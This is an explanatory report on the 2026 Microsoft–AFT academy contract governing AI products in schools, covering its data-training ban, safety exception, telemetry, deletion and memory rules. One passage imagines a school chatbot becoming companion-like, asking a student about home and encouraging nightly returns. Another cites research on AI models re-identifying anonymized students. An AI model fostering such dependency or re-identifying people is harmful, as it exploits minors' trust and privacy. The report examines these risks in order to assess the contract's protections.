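# The Microsoft and American Federation of Teachers Agreement on AI in Schools

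## The parties, the training academy and the September 2026 agreement

The National AI Safety & Privacy Standard is a contract about artificial intelligence in American schools. Microsoft signed it in September 2026 with the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a teacher-training body of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). The AFT is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. The Standard's ten principles limit what Microsoft may do with data from students and teachers, prohibit certain kinds of chatbot, and give schools control over settings, deletion and new features. A school district that licenses Microsoft's AI products for education can ask the company to write the principles into its own agreement, and the district can then enforce them itself.

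Three people presented the Standard in New York on 9 September 2026: AFT president Randi Weingarten, Microsoft vice chair and president Brad Smith, and Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City affiliate. Weingarten and Smith spoke at UFT headquarters, where the Academy is also based, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). A week earlier, New York City had announced a one-year halt to much student use of AI. In the AFT press release, Weingarten said the union had acted "because no one else, including the federal government, has stepped up".

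Smith and Weingarten had signed the contract electronically two days earlier, on 7 September, Labor Day. The full text is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a 31-page "memorandum of agreement". It is binding, although documents with that name are often loose statements of intent. Its preamble makes every requirement mandatory, and a company that cannot meet the requirements cannot take part. The principles run for two years, to September 2028, unless both sides renew them in writing. A company can leave earlier with 60 days' notice.

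### Who is a party and who is not

The contract lists the Academy and Microsoft as parties, followed by seven blank entries for other AI companies. Weingarten signed for the Academy, with her AFT title under her name. The AFT is not listed as a party, but several clauses give it powers, including the power to revoke Microsoft's participation after a serious breach that the company fails to fix. The contract does not name the UFT.

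The parties to the agreement are Microsoft and the Academy, as Sparks (2026) correctly reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*. K-12 Dive, a trade publication, described it as an agreement between Microsoft and two unions, as did the AFT's headline. The UFT helped launch the Academy and lends it rooms, but nothing in the document indicates that this local union of New York teachers can take Microsoft to court under it.

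The AFT has about 1.8 million members, including many who do not teach, such as nurses, public employees and school support staff. Its largest affiliate, the UFT, accounts for about 200,000 of those members. The National Education Association (NEA), the country's largest teachers' union with about 3 million members, has no part in the contract.

Microsoft works with schools through a division called Microsoft Elevate (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, December 2026). Much of what it sells to schools is the same software it sells to offices, including the Microsoft 365 suite and the AI assistant Copilot. It also makes tools for lessons, such as Reading Progress, which helps teachers analyze how fluently a child reads and generates passages to practise on. Microsoft's education policy director told Congress that a teacher can ask for a text about sports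 at a third-grade level that uses the words the class is learning (Knox, *Building an AI-Ready America*, 2026). Newer products include Learning Zone, which Microsoft advertises as giving teachers a live view of what students are doing, and Copilot notebooks, a workspace that students fill with their own materials.

The Standard applies only to generative AI products that a company designs and markets mainly for education. General-purpose products, such as office software, are outside it even when schools buy them. Google, the dominant supplier of technology to American schools, is also outside it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed its own binding agreement in November, which the AFT (2026) announced with the UFT.

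### What happens to a prompt

Readers need a rough idea of how these products work to understand most of the contract's terms. Suppose a ninth-grader pastes a draft essay into a school chatbot and asks whether her introduction is any good. The text she submits is the prompt. The product normally adds material she doesn't see, such as standing instructions from the company or the school, the earlier part of the conversation, and perhaps notes it saved about her in previous sessions, which the contract calls "Memory Files". The product sends all of this to a data center, where a language model processes it.

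A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of text. The system adds that piece to the text and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete. Giving a student feedback on her essay does not change the weights, but the service may store the essay and the reply on a server for as long as its retention settings allow. It also logs technical details such as errors and response times. Some services keep no prompts or replies beyond the session, which is called zero data retention.

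Training is a separate operation in which engineers feed a model large amounts of text, measure the errors in its predictions, and adjust the weights to reduce them. In later rounds they may use examples of good answers, or people's ratings of answers. If the student's essay were included, it would leave some trace in the weights, usually a faint one, though models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. There is no simple way to remove that trace later, and deleting the stored copy of the essay would not do it. This is the main reason to settle whether student work can be used for training before a school starts using a product.

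The contract defines training broadly, as any use of data to develop, fine-tune, update, improve or otherwise alter a model's "weights, parameters, or behaviors". Because the definition includes behaviors, a company could not easily argue that changing how a model responds without altering its weights falls outside it.

Two more terms, processor and controller, come from data-protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on someone else's instructions. When a district buys a chatbot and sets the rules for it, the district is usually the controller and the software company the processor. Microsoft describes itself as a processor in an addendum to the contract. The label determines each party's duties. When the law requires a parent's consent before a product collects data from a child under 13, the company must obtain it if it is a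 controller; if it is a processor, the school must obtain the consent or switch the product off. A controller must also have a process for answering families' questions, while a processor only has to give the school reasonable help with them.

### The ten principles

Microsoft published its own one-line summaries in a fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*. The summaries below follow the contract where the two documents differ in emphasis. "Data" means what the contract calls Covered Data, which is anything tied to an identifiable student and anything teachers, administrators and districts generate when they use the covered products.

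| | Principle | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No student or educator data for training | The company may not use the data to train or improve AI models, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security |
| 2 | Data minimization by design | It may collect only what the product strictly needs, and must assess the privacy risks of significant new features |
| 3 | The customer owns its data | It may not sell the data or use it for advertising; schools control export, retention and deletion |
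| 4 | Human oversight and explainability | Decisions about students and teachers must leave room for human review; no companion chatbots |
| 5 | Real accountability | The company must hold independent certifications, report breaches within 72 hours and put violations right |
| 6 | Security that matches the stakes | It must encrypt data where applicable, restrict staff access and pay for outside security tests every year |
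| 7 | Meaningful consent and transparency for families | It must publish plain-language guides and answers to common questions |
| 8 | Equity, accessibility and inclusion | It must build in accessibility, offer all students the same features and fund an independent study |
| 9 | No feature creep and no vendor lock-in | Schools get notice of important new features, can turn them off, and can take their data elsewhere |
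| 10 | Long-term data responsibility | The bans on training and sale outlast the contract permanently; duties to delete data and report breaches continue for a time |

A companion chatbot, in the fourth row, is one that a company designs to simulate friendship or to foster emotional attachment.

The principles' titles do not always match their terms. Principle 7 has "meaningful consent" in its title, but its terms cover guides, a list of common questions, webinars and a way for families to make inquiries. The rule on parental consent is in Principle 2 and applies only to children under 13. The agreement does not give parents of older students a right to refuse, though someone who read only the titles might reasonably think it did.

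Press headlines varied in how accurately they described the agreement. The full headline of *Microsoft is working with the American Federation of Teachers* (Cawley, 2026) adds "to work out how best to use AI in the classroom", which suggests a joint project on teaching. Engadget's headline for *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union* was more accurate, as it was about not using school data to train AI. Most of the agreement's 31 pages set conditions on data, safety and control. The agreement contains no view on which subjects benefit from AI or whether AI helps children learn, and it sets no minimum age. The nearest thing to teaching advice is a short list in Principle 4 of uses that the Academy will tell educators to avoid, such as grading by machine without human review.

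Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, on the day of the announcement, that the contract also doesn't keep AI out of classrooms. Josh Golin, who heads the online-safety nonprofit Fairplay, called the safety provisions meaningful but told the Associated Press that the agreement sidesteps whether these products belong in classrooms, and at what age. He worried that schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use the tools. The contract's preamble does little to ease that worry, since it presents the Standard as "a seal of excellence", and people tend to read a seal as a recommendation.

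### From the 2024 guardrails to a signed contract

Weingarten said in an email that the AFT sent to supporters that the union began its own work on AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She first met Smith in 2023 to discuss a partnership. That December, Microsoft announced a collaboration with the AFL-CIO, the federation of unions to which the AFT belongs. It came with a promise that Microsoft would stay neutral when AFL-CIO unions tried to organize workers, according to the blog post *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025). A linked arrangement with the AFT provided for workshops on career and technical education from 2024 to 2026. The two sides had therefore worked together for nearly three years when they signed the Standard.

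In 2024 the union published "Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools", a set of nine core principles. The guardrails were guidance for educators and did not bind any company. They later became teaching material, and Knox told Congress that the training based on them was among the Academy's most popular.

In July 2025, the AFT announced the Academy with the UFT and three AI companies: Microsoft as "lead partner", OpenAI as "founding partner", and Anthropic. They planned to spend $23 million over five years on free courses for AFT members, starting with teachers in kindergarten through twelfth grade. The courses would run from a base in New York and later from other centers. The Academy aimed to reach 400,000 educators by 2030, about one in ten of the country's teachers.

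The companies' shares are very unequal. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million over the five years, a little over half of the total. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) describes a $10 million commitment, with $8 million in money and $2 million in engineering help, computing access and technical guidance. Anthropic put in $500,000, which an AFT spokesperson described as its first-year contribution in CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI*. These amounts add up to $23 million, so the announced total includes OpenAI's in-kind help and only one year of Anthropic's money. Spread over 400,000 teachers, it comes to $57.50 each.

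How many teachers has the Academy trained? It does not appear to have published a running total, and the figures that are public come from single events:

- About 50 educators attended a three-hour workshop in San Antonio in September 2025.
- In February 2026 a virtual session drew 1,000 teachers, and an in-person session had to turn away about a hundred for lack of room. Both figures come from Rob Weil, who runs the Academy, by way of Knox's testimony.
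- About 50 teachers came to a session in New York on 18 March 2026 to build AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks of several steps, as Sparks (2026), in *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*, reported.

*National Academy for AI Instruction*, a page from the New York union UFT, reports more than 20 trainings since September 2025 that carry official professional-development credit, but gives no attendance figures. The goal of 400,000 teachers in five years works out to 80,000 a year, or a session the size of February's virtual one about every four or five days. To reach that goal, the Academy trains trainers, who go home and teach their colleagues. This could quickly increase the number of teachers trained, but it also makes them harder to count, and whether the Academy meets its goal could depend on what it accepts as training.

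Besides offering courses, the Academy drew up what Weingarten called "gold standards" on safety, privacy and data security for companies that wanted to work in schools. On 27 May 2026, she gave a speech at the National Press Club in Washington, published as *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (Weingarten, 2026). Around that time, she said the AI firms had "kept their promises" not to influence the Academy's curriculum. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reported that they had been slower to accept the gold standards in full because they would have to change their products. The article does not identify the products or the changes, but this is still the best available clue to what the bargaining was about, since the AFT has otherwise disclosed little beyond "months of intense negotiations".

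The speech contained a ten-point plan, and much of it went further than anything Microsoft later signed, though Weingarten told her audience, "I am not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks." She wanted schools to do without screens until third grade, barring a compelling reason such as a disability. She also wanted no AI tools that children use themselves in elementary schools, and no companion chatbots for anyone under 16. She asked for a tax on large technology companies to soften the loss of jobs to AI. The plan also called for "an enforceable privacy standard for AI in schools", as her June column, *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning*, put it (Weingarten, 2026).

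Fifteen weeks later, she had secured the privacy standard from one company, Microsoft. The contract also bans companion features for every user of a covered product, regardless of age. The limits on screens and on AI for young children were not included, and probably could not have been, since school systems decide those things rather than software suppliers. New York City and Los Angeles took up those limits separately.

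### A union academy on the companies' money

Microsoft provides more than half of the Academy's announced funding and is also accountable to the Academy for its promises under the Standard. Critics raised concerns about company involvement well before there was a contract. In *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025), Robin Lake, director of the Center on Reinventing Public Education, said, "These are private initiatives, and they are run by companies that have a stake." The bluntest criticism came after the signing, in the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The site is partisan and generally hostile to union leaderships, so its verdict was predictable, but the union did sign with a company that funds its academy.

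The union responds by pointing to who controls the courses. Educators design and lead them, the sessions include tools from several companies, and the unions own the course material, Gecker reported. In Share My Lesson's *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?*, John Holleran, an AFT member who teaches at the Academy, said the companies take no part in developing course content. Their representatives sometimes stop by to answer questions and hear what teachers think. Weingarten told Gecker that the union took the money because nobody else was offering to help: "We went to them — they didn't come to us."

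Most of this testimony comes from people involved in the arrangement, but reporters who covered the sessions found some support for it. The teachers in San Antonio tried Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT and Copilot, and Google is not one of the Academy's funders. But a photo caption in the same article describes a gathering in San Antonio that September as "a Microsoft AI skilling event". The NEA kept its own deal with Microsoft much smaller, at $325,000. Its policy director said the union was "very mindful of what a technology company stands to gain" when a union spreads word of its products. That concern applies even if every course is neutral between brands, because all of the companies gain when more teachers use AI.

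Control of the courses also has little bearing on the contract, because the union could go easy on Microsoft at the bargaining table even if teachers used Microsoft's money to write excellent lessons on chatbots. The May speech is decent evidence that it did not. In the speech, the union's leader proposed taxing her funders and banning their products in elementary schools, and complained that they were dragging their feet. A leader anxious to please them would be unlikely to do this.

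The contract makes some concessions to Microsoft. It leaves out general-purpose software and exempts two public-speaking tools, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, from the list of prohibited data practices. It also gives the company until the end of 2027 to obtain a certificate in AI management. A negotiation with any large supplier might have produced the same concessions, so they are weak evidence of the grant's influence.

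The Academy can revoke Microsoft's place in the Standard, but it would then be acting against its largest funder. The contract does not mention the $12.5 million or provide for what would happen to it in a dispute. An arrangement with less conflict of interest was possible, and the union does not dispute the principle of independence from AI companies. Weingarten's ten-point plan asks the federal government to develop AI safety research and teacher training that are independent of the companies that make AI. The Academy would not qualify as independent under its present funding.

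## What Microsoft may do with a student's essay

Dana, a hypothetical 14-year-old, has written a 900-word essay for English class about the summer her parents separated. It describes a fight on vacation, her father's drinking and a night when her younger brother hid in the car. She pastes the essay into a chatbot and asks whether the ending works. This example assumes that the chatbot is a covered product, that Dana has signed in with her school account, and that her district has added the Standard to its agreement with Microsoft. If the district had not done so, she would have only Microsoft's general terms and the law to rely on.

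Dana is 14, and Microsoft reported in 2025 that students aged 13 and over were using its Copilot Chat assistant. The contract's rule on parental consent covers only younger students, so the contract does not require anyone to ask Dana's parents before the product receives an account of their separation.

### What Microsoft may collect

The contract defines Student Data as "any information that is directly related to an identifiable student". Its examples include prompts, AI replies tied to a student, grades, behavioral patterns, device identifiers, location and metadata. Anyone in doubt about an item must treat it as Student Data. The definition therefore covers Dana's essay, the chatbot's reply and the record of which laptop she used. The contract also covers the assignment her teacher wrote in the product, as educator data.

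The contract also covers the passage about Dana's father's drinking, but only because she typed it in. He is neither a student nor a customer, and the contract gives him no claim of his own over the passage.

Principle 2 allows the company to collect, process or store only what is "strictly necessary" to deliver the product. This may include Dana's school, class, teacher, device and rough location, if the product genuinely needs them. The principle then lists practices that a company may not engage in without the district's explicit written approval:

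- precise or continuous location tracking, apart from documented safety or operational needs
- behavioral tracking, keystroke logging and continuous passive monitoring of attention
- long-term profiling of students or teachers
- biometric data of any kind, including face recognition, voice prints, gaze tracking and guesses about emotion
- data beyond what the immediate session, administrative controls or oversight require

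Public accounts left out the written approval. In its press release, the AFT announced that "students can never be tracked". Gioino reported that companies "cannot track students", and Engadget also described a ban. Microsoft came closer to the contract's text in its fact sheet, writing that tracking, profiling and biometrics "require limits and review". Under the contract, Microsoft cannot log Dana's keystrokes unless her district agrees in writing. This protects her, but the clause sets no time limit on that approval and doesn't require the district to tell her parents.

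How much this matters depends on how carefully districts read what they sign. Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) praised the "strong data minimization requirements" but objected that the agreement leaves schools to execute and enforce it, which they are in no position to do. Under the approval clause, for example, a technology director who wants to try an attention-monitoring feature could approve it for a whole district, perhaps as one item in a longer form.

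The two public-speaking tools, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, are entirely exempt from the list. Some exemption makes sense because a tool that coaches a speaker has to analyze a voice, and one that shows progress has to compare attempts over time. According to the exemption clause, the tools process only what is needed for coaching, during an activity the student has started, and not for monitoring or profiling.

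However, that reason requires an exemption only for voice analysis and saved practice results. The actual exemption covers every item on the list, including location tracking, keystroke logging, and the contract's rule on consent for children under 13. Federal law on children's data, the ban on training, and the rest of the contract still apply to both tools.

Microsoft must also complete a privacy impact assessment before it activates a new feature that is reasonably likely to raise the risk to students. It does this "in accordance with its standard practices", so it chooses the method. A district can ask for the relevant documents, subject to confidentiality.

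### Who owns the essay and who can read it

All Covered Data belongs "exclusively to the EDU Customer and its students", and Microsoft has no ownership interest in it. The contract does not divide ownership between Dana and her district. In practice, the district has most of the control because it can export the data, set how long the product keeps it, and order its deletion.

Microsoft may not sell, license, share or transfer the essay except to provide the service, comply with the law or "ensure the safety of minors". It may not use the essay for advertising, research or product development. The exception for minors' safety is loosely worded and does not specify a recipient or a level of danger. It would presumably allow Microsoft to pass Dana's essay to the authorities if the essay described abuse at home. The conditions of the safety exception described below should still apply to such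 a transfer, because they govern any use of Covered Data for safety.

Microsoft must keep Covered Data in North America or the European Union, and the district must be able to find out which region holds its data. Within the company, only employees who need access for their role may have it. They must sign in with more than one proof of identity, and Microsoft must log each time they open the data and keep the logs for at least 180 days. An employee who leaves must lose access within 24 hours.

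Other companies may also handle the essay. A subprocessor is an outside firm that processes data for the main supplier, for instance by hosting it or running a model. Microsoft must publish a list of these firms and give districts a way to get "reasonable advance notice" of new ones. A district with privacy or security concerns may object, and if that fails, it can end its subscription to the affected product without a penalty. The contract doesn't set a number of days for the notice, so it doesn't rule out the 30 days in Microsoft's general terms. Microsoft had cut the notice for new AI subprocessors in those terms from six months to 30 days in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). A school board might not meet within that time.

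The contract does not limit who can read the essay at school. It imposes duties on Microsoft and expressly none on the district, so whether a principal can open Dana's chat depends on the district's settings, its policies and education law.

### When the essay must be gone

The district sets how long the product keeps prompts and replies. That could be a school year or, where the product supports zero data retention, only until the session ends. If the essay is stored and Dana's mother wants it erased, she has to persuade a district administrator to either use the deletion tools or send Microsoft a verified written request, because the contract gives the district the power to start a deletion.

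Microsoft then has up to 180 days to permanently delete the essay from its active systems. If the district starts the deletion on 15 January 2027, the deadline is 14 July. Microsoft has a separate limit of 180 days to delete backup copies or make them "commercially unrecoverable". The wording leaves open whether the two periods run at the same time. If the backup period begins only when the active copy is deleted, the last copy could remain until 10 January 2028, almost a year after the request. A district can settle the question in its own agreement, since the contract calls for a "contractually agreed timeline".

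Microsoft can keep a copy longer if the law or a documented legal hold requires it, or if the company reasonably needs the copy for a safety or security investigation. If the district asks, Microsoft must confirm in writing that it has completed a deletion.

Besides its permanent bans, Principle 10 sets end dates for two duties that outlast the contract. The duty to delete data on the district's instruction lasts two years or until the company no longer holds any of the data, whichever is later. The duty to report a breach ends at whichever of those two points comes first.

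That last rule conflicts with Principle 9, which requires Microsoft to report breaches for as long as it or a subprocessor has the data. Suppose the contract ends in September 2028 and a legal hold keeps Dana's essay on a server until 2032. If someone steals it in 2031, Microsoft would have to report the theft under Principle 9 but not under Principle 10. Sparks described a "permanent responsibility" to alert customers, which Principle 10 doesn't support. The contract's guiding rule, "When in doubt, protect the students", favors the longer duty, and state breach laws may require a report anyway.

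### What the product may remember about her

After reading Dana's essay, the product might save in its Memory Files that she is in ninth grade, likes blunt feedback and has parents who recently separated. Under the contract, all such notes are Covered Data, even when they are only summaries or preferences.

Dana must be able to view, in plain language, what the product has saved about her, delete it permanently, and switch memory off without losing access to the service. The company may use the notes only to serve her. For younger students, a parent acts through the district, but the contract doesn't specify an age cutoff. At 14, Dana could probably use these controls herself. Her district must also be able to turn memory off for everyone.

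These are among the few rights in the contract that belong to a student personally, and they have two weaknesses. One is that the contract gives no test for telling memory from profiling. Notes that build up over four years of high school would look a lot like a long-term profile, which requires written approval, while memory requires only the controls just described.

The other is a contradiction about who must act. Under Principle 2, a district "must disable" memory features that its retention and deletion rules don't govern, but under Principle 5, nothing in the Standard imposes an obligation on a district or requires it to change its settings. If old notes about Dana's family turned up in a later session, Microsoft could say the district should have disabled the feature, and the district could reply that Principle 5 left it under no obligation to do so.

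### The ban on training

Principle 1 prohibits a company from using Covered Data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". The only exception is for safety and security. A district can approve keystroke logging in writing, but it cannot approve training.

The word "benchmark" extends the ban beyond changes to a model's weights. For instance, engineers could not give Dana's essay to two versions of a chatbot to find out which gives better advice on endings, even though neither version would learn from it.

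The ban would still apply if Microsoft removed Dana's name from her essay, because it covers data that a company has de-identified, aggregated or transformed. Under the contract, "De-identification is not a loophole". The ban also covers synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that imitate real ones, if it is derived from student work. Engineers who wanted practice essays about family trouble could ask a model to invent ten thousand of them from scratch, but they could not give the model Dana's essay and ask for variations with different names and a different vacation, or use a generator that they had tuned on student work.

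The contract calls the ban retroactive, so if Dana pasted another essay into the product in 2025, Microsoft cannot train on that one either. But the clause covers only future use of old data, so it doesn't require a company to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on student work.

The ban also binds subsidiaries, subprocessors and partners. This matters because Microsoft doesn't make every model it offers. In 2025, it described Copilot Chat as running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The ban doesn't cover outside models that "the user" adds and the company does not provide. If Dana's teacher connected another firm's model to the product, the Standard would not stop that firm from training on what the class typed.

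### The safety exception

Suppose Dana's essay includes a line about nights when she does not want to wake up. A safety system should notice it. Many such systems are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm" and "no concern". Running a classifier over the essay means processing Covered Data, and making the classifier better may mean training it on passages like hers. The contract permits both under these conditions:

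- The processing must be reasonably necessary to deal with harm to users or threats to the product's security. The examples include self-harm, grooming, bullying, threats of violence and unauthorized access.
- The company may use the data only for that purpose. It may not use it for general model training, profiling, personalization, advertising, market research or unrelated products.
- It may process only the minimum it needs. If one paragraph raised the alarm, there should be a reason for keeping the other eight.
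- It may keep the data only as long as the safety purpose or the law requires, and must then delete or de-identify it.
- It must have records available for audit that show what it processed, why and for how long.
- It may not use the data to improve a general-purpose or generative model, except to the limited extent that it is testing or improving a specific safety classifier, safeguard or function.
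- Anyone applying the exception must read it narrowly, and the company has the burden of showing that it met every condition.

Microsoft may, in some circumstances, train a model on a student's words. The AFT press release omits this exception and says that companies "cannot use student data to train AI". The fact sheet and most news reports mention the exception.

Some exception is hard to avoid, because a school chatbot that cannot recognize a child in danger would be worse than one that learns from a few alarming passages. The condition about general-purpose models works well when the classifier is a separate program, since engineers can improve it without changing the chatbot. The condition is harder to apply when a company builds safety functions into "a broader model", which the contract also allows. Chatbots increasingly work this way, and the same model that comments on an essay has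 learned to respond carefully to signs of self-harm. Using Dana's paragraph to improve that response would change the weights that produce everything else the model writes.

Microsoft could argue that the condition allows this, because the engineers are improving a "specific" safety function. But changes to shared weights can't be confined to safety, and the contract resolves doubts against the company. In the annual no-training statement, which the Academy can request, Microsoft must also confirm that no improvements passed from safety systems into any other model or product. That would be hard to confirm if the safety system and the product were one model. The stricter reading seems better, though the contract would be clearer if it required companies to keep classifiers trained on student data separate.

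### Telemetry and the word "generative"

When Dana submits her essay, the product also generates technical records. One might show that somebody in the district sent a 900-word prompt at 8:40 in the evening, waited six seconds and asked for a second version of the reply. If a company removes everything that could reasonably link such records to a student or teacher, they become Telemetry Data and are no longer Covered Data. They are then subject to a separate, shorter list of restrictions instead of the main training ban.

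The contract's definition allows a company to link Telemetry Data to a particular district only for purposes such as security, debugging and capacity planning, and "to make product improvements". The company may not use any Telemetry Data, "directly or indirectly", for generative-model training, student profiling, personalizing replies to an individual student, advertising, marketing or behavioral inference. For data that isn't linked to a district, the definition prohibits only these uses.

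A generative model produces text, images or sound. A chatbot service usually also depends on models that predict, sort or rank. One might forecast how many servers the service will need on a Sunday evening. Another might route each prompt to a small or large model, or select the suggested questions that appear under a reply. None of these is a generative model, so a company could plausibly train them on Telemetry Data and call the result a product improvement.

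The restrictions would prohibit some of these projects. Predicting which students are likely to give up on a task would involve behavioral inference. Counting requests for a second version as bad ratings and adjusting the chatbot to avoid them would be generative-model training. The word "indirectly" should also rule out training a ranking model on telemetry and then using its scores to train the chatbot. Server forecasting and prompt routing appear to be allowed. Forecasting is harmless, but routing determines how good an answer a student like Dana gets.

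A counterargument is that Principle 1 forbids using even de-identified data derived from Covered Data to improve "any AI model". The record of Dana's 900-word prompt began as metadata about an identifiable student, so it could count as derived data. But directly under the sentence on loopholes, the contract states that "De-identified data may be used for Telemetry Data". A specific permission placed right after a general ban normally limits the ban, so Microsoft would have the stronger case. A district that wants to close this gap could ask to have the word "generative" removed from its version, which would then ban training any model with telemetry.

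The fact sheet summarizes Principle 3 as a promise that customers' data cannot be "used for ads or product development". This is correct for Covered Data, and the contract uses almost the same words. But a parent reading the summary would probably not guess that another category of data from the same chat may go toward "product improvements". ABC News, carrying an Associated Press report, widened the claim to "the data it collects", which is wrong because Microsoft also collects telemetry. Sparks did report that telemetry may be used to improve products.

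### Whether de-identified data stays de-identified

The rules on telemetry rest on the assumption that nobody can re-identify a student once a company has anonymized her data. Sparks pointed to a growing body of research against that assumption, in which AI models often easily re-identified people from anonymized data by combining background facts, writing style and other details they inferred. She noted that no study had used student data.

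Her own example resembles Dana's case. A teacher uploads notes on reading support, including one method for students with a particular type of dyslexia. A student's essay describes a family fight on a vacation in Maine and shows signs of the same condition. A different teacher asks an AI tool to help write a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. Even if none of the three documents names the child, together they could reveal who she is, her disability and what happened at home.

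A rough calculation with invented figures shows how so few facts can identify a student. Suppose a district has 20,000 students spread evenly over 13 grades, or about 1,540 in ninth grade. If one in 20 has this reading difficulty, 77 remain. If one in 50 of those has parents who separated over the summer, the expected number is about 1.5, and adding a vacation in Maine probably narrows it to a single student. The calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated, which is never quite true, but the number falls so fast that this hardly matters. Language models make the attack easier because they can extract such facts from ordinary prose, which once took a patient human reader.

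For Dana's essay, this research supports how the Academy and Microsoft wrote the training ban. An essay about a family remains identifying after someone deletes the names, so a rule that exempted de-identified essays would have done little to protect her.

The consequences for telemetry are less clear. Response times and error codes contain no details about a student's life, and the definition covers only "technical and operational data", so telemetry should never include the text of an essay. Personal details could still get in through free text, for instance when an error report copies part of the prompt that caused a crash. Rare combinations of technical details might also identify a student. In a school with 12 ninth-graders, someone with the class schedule might be able to tell who wrote a prompt from its time and the type of device.

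The definition's test is whether the data could "reasonably" identify or be linked to a student. As models improve, records that can't reasonably be linked to a student in 2026 could become linkable two years later. The definition does not require Microsoft or anyone outside it to repeat the test. Old records that became linkable would no longer meet the definition and should count as Covered Data again, but someone would have to notice the change for them to be treated that way.

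### What Microsoft's earlier terms already covered

Many of these protections are older than the Standard. Microsoft's fact sheet describes the commitments as principles the company has "long championed". The data protection addendum that Microsoft (2025) applied to its business and school customers from April 2025 already let customers keep ownership of their data and barred user profiling and advertising unless the customer instructed otherwise. In *Products provided by your organization*, a notice for school products that an unrelated website has reposted, Microsoft promises not to sell or rent student data or to collect more than school purposes require.

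Microsoft's general product terms, in the August 2026 version, also ruled out using customer data to train "any generative AI foundation model", except on the customer's "documented instructions". A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as the one behind Copilot. The ban did not mention smaller models or models that aren't generative. The exception is also broader than it sounds, because under the 2025 addendum a customer's documented instructions include the agreement itself, the product's documentation and the way the customer configures its features. Microsoft's terms therefore left more room for training on students' essays than the Standard does, though this doesn't mean Microsoft did so.

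| Matter | Microsoft's earlier terms | The Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training of generative foundation models on customer data, except on the customer's instructions | No use of Covered Data to improve any AI model, except for safety and security |
| Ownership | The customer owns its data and the AI's output | The district and its students own both |
| Advertising and profiling | Neither, unless the customer instructs it | No advertising at all; long-term profiling only with written approval |
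| Location | Any country where Microsoft or its subprocessors operate, with set regions for storing data in core services | North America or the European Union |
| Deletion | After a subscription ends, 90 days to retrieve data, then deletion within another 90 | Within 180 days of the district's request, with a 180-day limit for backups |

The wider training ban and the limit on location are the clearest gains, and the deletion rule is a smaller one. Its 180 days equal the two older 90-day periods combined, but the rule now sets a deadline when a district deletes data in the middle of a subscription. The addendum let customers delete data at any time, though its section on retention set no deadline for Microsoft to finish.

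The older terms may protect Dana better in one respect. The 2025 addendum treated data that was "de-identified but not anonymized" as personal data, and allowed Microsoft to make statistics from usage logs only for a short list of business purposes, such as billing, forecasting and product strategy. The telemetry clause is looser about purposes. A district that adopts the Standard can keep the older protection, because the contract preserves any stronger terms in the district's existing agreement. But the district would have to check which terms those are, because Microsoft issued a new edition of the addendum in November 2026.

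A district still has to adopt the Standard separately. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), a log of revisions to its general product terms, has no entry on the Standard through 15 November, two weeks after the company began offering it to districts. If Dana's district never asked for the Standard, her essay would appear to fall under the general terms, whose training ban covers only generative foundation models.

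## What an AI tool may do in the classroom

Principles 4, 8 and 9 cover how AI products behave when students and teachers use them. Microsoft must build or disable certain features, the district chooses the settings, and the teacher decides what to do with the output. Four situations at Dana's school show how this works. As before, her district has added the Standard to its agreement, and the tools are covered products.

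### A chatbot that acts like a friend

After the chatbot helps with her essay, Dana goes back to it most evenings. By the third week, it asks how things are at home before she mentions homework. When she types good night, it replies that it enjoyed their talk and hopes to hear from her tomorrow.

The contract between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction prohibits "companion-style or relationship-oriented features" designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency, simulate friendship, encourage users to disclose sensitive information, or "keep students engaged for longer than the learning task requires". Principle 4 does not let a district waive the ban.

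Dana's chatbot is doing most of what the clause describes. Whether Microsoft has broken the rule depends on the word "designed". A language model can pick up a warm, personal manner from the conversations it learned from, without any engineer planning it, and Microsoft could call that a flaw. This defense would be weaker if parents had reported the behavior and the company hadn't fixed it. A violation would be easier to show if the chatbot had a name and a life story, or messaged Dana after two days away, because somebody has to build those features.

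The wording also does not cover features that hold a student's attention by other means. A counter that rewards Dana for using the tool 30 days in a row might keep her on it longer than her homework requires, but a counter is hard to describe as "companion-style".

Sparks described the banned products as chatbots that simulate human relationships and provide continuous, personalized social or emotional support. The contract doesn't mention emotional support, so a product can presumably still respond kindly to an essay about a divorce.

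Microsoft must also show users that they are using AI. One indicator at the start of a session is enough, as long as the user stays in a clearly identified AI product. Students must get age-appropriate notices that the output may be wrong. These notices would do little for Dana, who already knows that she is typing to software.

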